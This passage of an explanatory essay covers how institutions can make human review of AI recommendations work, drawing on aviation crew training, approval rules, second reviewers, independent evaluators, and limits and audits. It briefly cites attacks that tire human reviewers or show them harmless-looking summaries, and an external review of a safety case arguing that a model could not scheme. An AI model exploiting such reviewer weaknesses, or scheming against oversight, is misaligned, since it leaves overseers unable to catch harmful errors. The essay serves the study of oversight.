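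### Training juniors to speak up and captains to listen

A nurse who spots an error may be unable to get a physician to listen, and measuring the catch rate does not solve that problem. Aviation addresses it with crew resource management (CRM), which airlines developed around 1980 after investigators faulted the crew in several accidents. Shively, Lachter and colleagues, at NASA and San José State University, describe CRM as using knowledge of human factors to ensure that teams use all their resources, including every member's opinion.

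Crew resource management (CRM) courses teach junior crew members to state the problem, explain why it matters and propose an action, instead of hinting. If the captain does not respond, they repeat the challenge. Under some versions of the "two-challenge rule", a crew member may take control if the second challenge also gets no adequate answer. Captains learn to invite objections and respond to them. Crews practice in simulators and discuss the recording afterward.

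Training juniors to raise errors and training superiors to act on them both matter. In the earlier example, a junior noticed 80 percent of errors, raised 70 percent of those and persuaded the superior in 60 percent of those cases, so 34 percent of all errors were caught. If training gets the junior to raise 85 percent of the errors noticed, the share caught rises to 41 percent. If it also gets the superior to act on 80 percent of the errors raised, the share rises to 54 percent.

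The evidence that crew resource management training changes behavior is fairly good. Eduardo Salas and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 published accounts and found that people generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently in simulators or on the job. Paul O'Connor and colleagues (2008) pooled 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behavior. But a short course may not be enough. Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned about 70 practicing anesthesiologists to a workshop on speaking up or a control group, and found no difference in how often they spoke up in a simulated operation.

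The effect of crew resource management (CRM) training on accidents is much less certain, and Salas and colleagues could not tell whether it had made flying safer. Airline accidents have become rarer since 1980, but aircraft, navigation and warning systems have also improved. Accidents are also too rare for most airlines to compare crews with and without the training.

Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) studied a training program based on crew resource management at US veterans' hospitals. Annual surgical mortality fell by 18 percent at 74 hospitals that had received the training and by 7 percent at 34 that had not yet done so. The hospitals were not randomly assigned, and the program included briefings and checklists, so speaking up may account for only part of the difference.

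Institutions can also change who checks whom. *Flight Crew Teamwork and Decision-Making*, a thesis at City, University of London, examined serious airline events from 2000 to 2020 and found that most happened while the captain was flying and the co-pilot was monitoring. A captain who monitors a co-pilot does not have to challenge a superior. By the same reasoning, a junior doctor could decide first on an AI recommendation and the consultant could then check the decision.

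None of this research involved an AI tool. A CRM course for reviewers would have to prepare seniors for a harder case, in which a junior objects to the software's recommendation and the senior agrees with it.

### Replacing silence with approval

An institution can stop treating silence as consent by requiring explicit approval, naming the person who must give it, and holding the action until they do. The main drawback of these rules is delay, and nobody appears to have published a controlled test of them for AI recommendations.

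Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations a day, 10 of them bad, and a supervisor has time to read 20. If the unread ones go ahead, about eight bad recommendations take effect each day. If they wait for her, those eight do no harm, but about 72 good ones are delayed too, and by the end of a five-day week she has 400 unread cases.

Most proposals therefore require approval only where an error would be serious. If 20 of the 100 recommendations could do lasting damage, the supervisor can read those 20 and let the rest proceed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends individual approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people, and lighter monitoring for others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers.

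Deciding which cases those are is difficult. If the tool's own confidence determines what counts as uncertain, its confident errors will never reach a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the right number of approval prompts as an open research question, because people approve mechanically when there are too many, and when there are too few, a prompt may come only after an irreversible step. An attacker could also exploit the prompts. The Singapore document cites Google DeepMind's work on attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

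Letting reviewers edit a proposed action, as well as approve or reject it, can also help. Amazon's platform for AI agents offers developers a simple confirmation and a mode that returns control to a person, who can change the details or add context before the action runs. With the second option, a caseworker could correct a name instead of having to choose between stopping a family's payments and rejecting the whole recommendation.

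### A second reviewer

Adding another person can help catch errors, but how much depends on whether that person really checks. The AI Act requires two people to verify some biometric matches.

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 40 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent. But suppose the second reviewer simply copies the first in 80 percent of cases and judges independently in the rest. Then:

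share that both miss = 0.4 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 35 percent

Out of 1,000 errors, one reviewer misses 400, two independent reviewers miss 160, and two reviewers with this much copying miss 352. The institution pays for two reviews in both of the latter cases, but the copying second reviewer catches only 48 additional errors, a fifth of the 240 that an independent one catches.

Skitka also used her simulated flights to test whether a second person helps catch errors. She compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students who flew alone. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped monitor the instruments and did multiplication problems. The pairs missed as many events and followed as many wrong directives as the students who flew alone. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later published the same finding in an aviation psychology journal.

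In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Kathleen Mosier and colleagues ran a parallel simulation with professional pilots. Two-person crews still made errors of both kinds. But no pilots flew alone in that experiment, so by itself it cannot show how much a second pilot helped.

Adding a second checker may not catch more errors, and one likely reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who shared the checking with a partner, and expected only the team's result to count, made fewer checks and each found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the two partners found no more failures than one person working alone.

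Loafing on that scale would not always cancel the gain from adding a second person. If a person working alone finds 60 percent of failures and each partner finds 45 percent, two independent partners would together still find about 70 percent. The reduced effort would cancel the gain by itself only if a person working alone already found almost 90 percent. Below that level, if the experiments show no gain, the partners must also have missed many of the same failures, or the experiments were too small to detect it.

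When participants working in pairs expected individual feedback, each checked about as carefully as people working alone, and the pair found more failures than one person. This is the best evidence for naming the person responsible for each approval, although the experiments used conventional automation rather than AI and no participant outranked another. It suggests that each reviewer should know that someone will look at their individual results.

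People may also put in less effort when their partner is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had students (42, according to The Psychologist) inspect circuit board images for defects. Some believed they were working in a team with a robot and saw its results. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Onnasch said that people working in a team found fewer defects after only about 90 minutes. She expected a greater loss of motivation in longer shifts with little feedback.

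An institution can make a second review more useful by hiding the first reviewer's decision until the second reviewer has finished. If both reviewers see the tool's recommendation, though, they may still make the same mistake. A second reviewer who works from the original evidence, without seeing the recommendation, is a better check.

### Making it safer to disagree

Reviewers will approve bad advice if disagreeing is too burdensome, even when two of them look at each case. The easiest change is to the paperwork. Suppose a reviewer decides 100 cases a day, overrides the advice in five, and spends three minutes explaining each override. Explaining every decision this way would take five hours, but she could pick a reason from a list for every case in about 17 minutes, at ten seconds each. Disagreeing would then take no more paperwork than agreeing. The reasons will not prove that she thought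 about each case, since the analysts in Anthropic's trial gave good reasons that they had taken from the agent.

Evidence on accountability is mixed and comes from flight-simulator studies that did not involve AI advice. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites simulator research in which people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect in a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers. Pilots in that study who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

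Aviation has long protected people who object. Since the 1970s, US pilots have been able to report safety problems to a confidential system run by NASA. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty. A hospital could likewise promise not to discipline anyone for overriding an AI tool in good faith, even if the tool turned out to be right. That promise would not bind a jury, so the hospital would also have to cover the costs of any malpractice suit.

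A reviewer outside the chain of command has less to fear from the people whose decisions she checks. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that no one who benefits from approving an output should be responsible for overseeing it. AI companies have begun to apply a version of this. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements under which METR and three other organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

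METR used this independence in November, when it said that an Anthropic risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. But in METR's own assessment of that acceleration, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of material they cannot see. The evaluators also depend on the companies for access, and they assess systems and safety claims, not individual outputs.

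External reviewers can question the assumption that human review works at all. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme, meaning secretly pursue goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers objected that DeepMind relied on human oversight without specifying what it consisted of. They also doubted the comparison of AI systems with human employees, because AI systems work faster, can all fail in the same way and may produce more than people can realistically review.

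### Limits and audits in place of approvals

Some researchers conclude that institutions should stop relying on people to approve individual outputs. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, accepts that a person can oversee a narrow tool by judging whether its score makes sense in a wider context. But a general-purpose model takes over the analysis. The paper calls it incoherent to expect both the time savings of automation and a human check on the analysis, because checking it properly means redoing most of the work.

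For agents that take many steps, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each action "impossible by construction". Even simple outputs can overwhelm reviewers. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI model's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's weak points or concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops did not measure which approach caught more errors.

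The alternative is to limit what the system may do and to audit its decisions as a whole. A simple formula shows why this can be more effective than better review. With *e* again as the tool's error rate and *c* as the catch rate, let *H* be the harm from each uncaught error. Then:

average harm per case = *e* × (1 − *c*) × *H*

An institution can limit the harm from each error by restricting what its AI tool may do. A benefits agency, for example, might let its tool delay one payment but never end a family's benefits. If reviewers catch 20 percent of errors, a limit that halves the harm from each error also halves the total harm. To achieve the same reduction through review, the institution would have to triple the catch rate to 60 percent. Audits can lower the error rate, because the agency can repair or withdraw a tool that is wrong too often.

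Audits can also reveal failures that individuals miss. Suppose reviewers record their own answers before seeing the tool's, and are right 75 percent of the time. If the tool's accuracy fell from 90 percent to 60, 50 and then 0, as in the heart-sound trial, their first answers would disagree with it 30 percent of the time initially, then 45, 50 and 75 percent. A hospital that pooled these answers could see the change even if no physician did. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions at scale.

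Limits and audits also have weaknesses. To set limits, someone has to foresee which actions are dangerous, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every way a flexible agent might fail. Limits can also block useful actions. Auditors need a reliable record of what the system did and a way to determine what it should have done, and they too may defer to the tool or to the managers who bought it.

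Gaube and colleagues describe complementary layers of oversight. One person may correct a single output as it appears, developers may look for patterns over days or weeks, and compliance officers may enforce the rules. Anthropic's test of coding agents also supports adding automated checks, since its classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. But an audit usually finds a harmful decision after it has taken effect, so a family that wrongly lost its payments in March benefits from an audit in June only if the agency also reopens the family's case.
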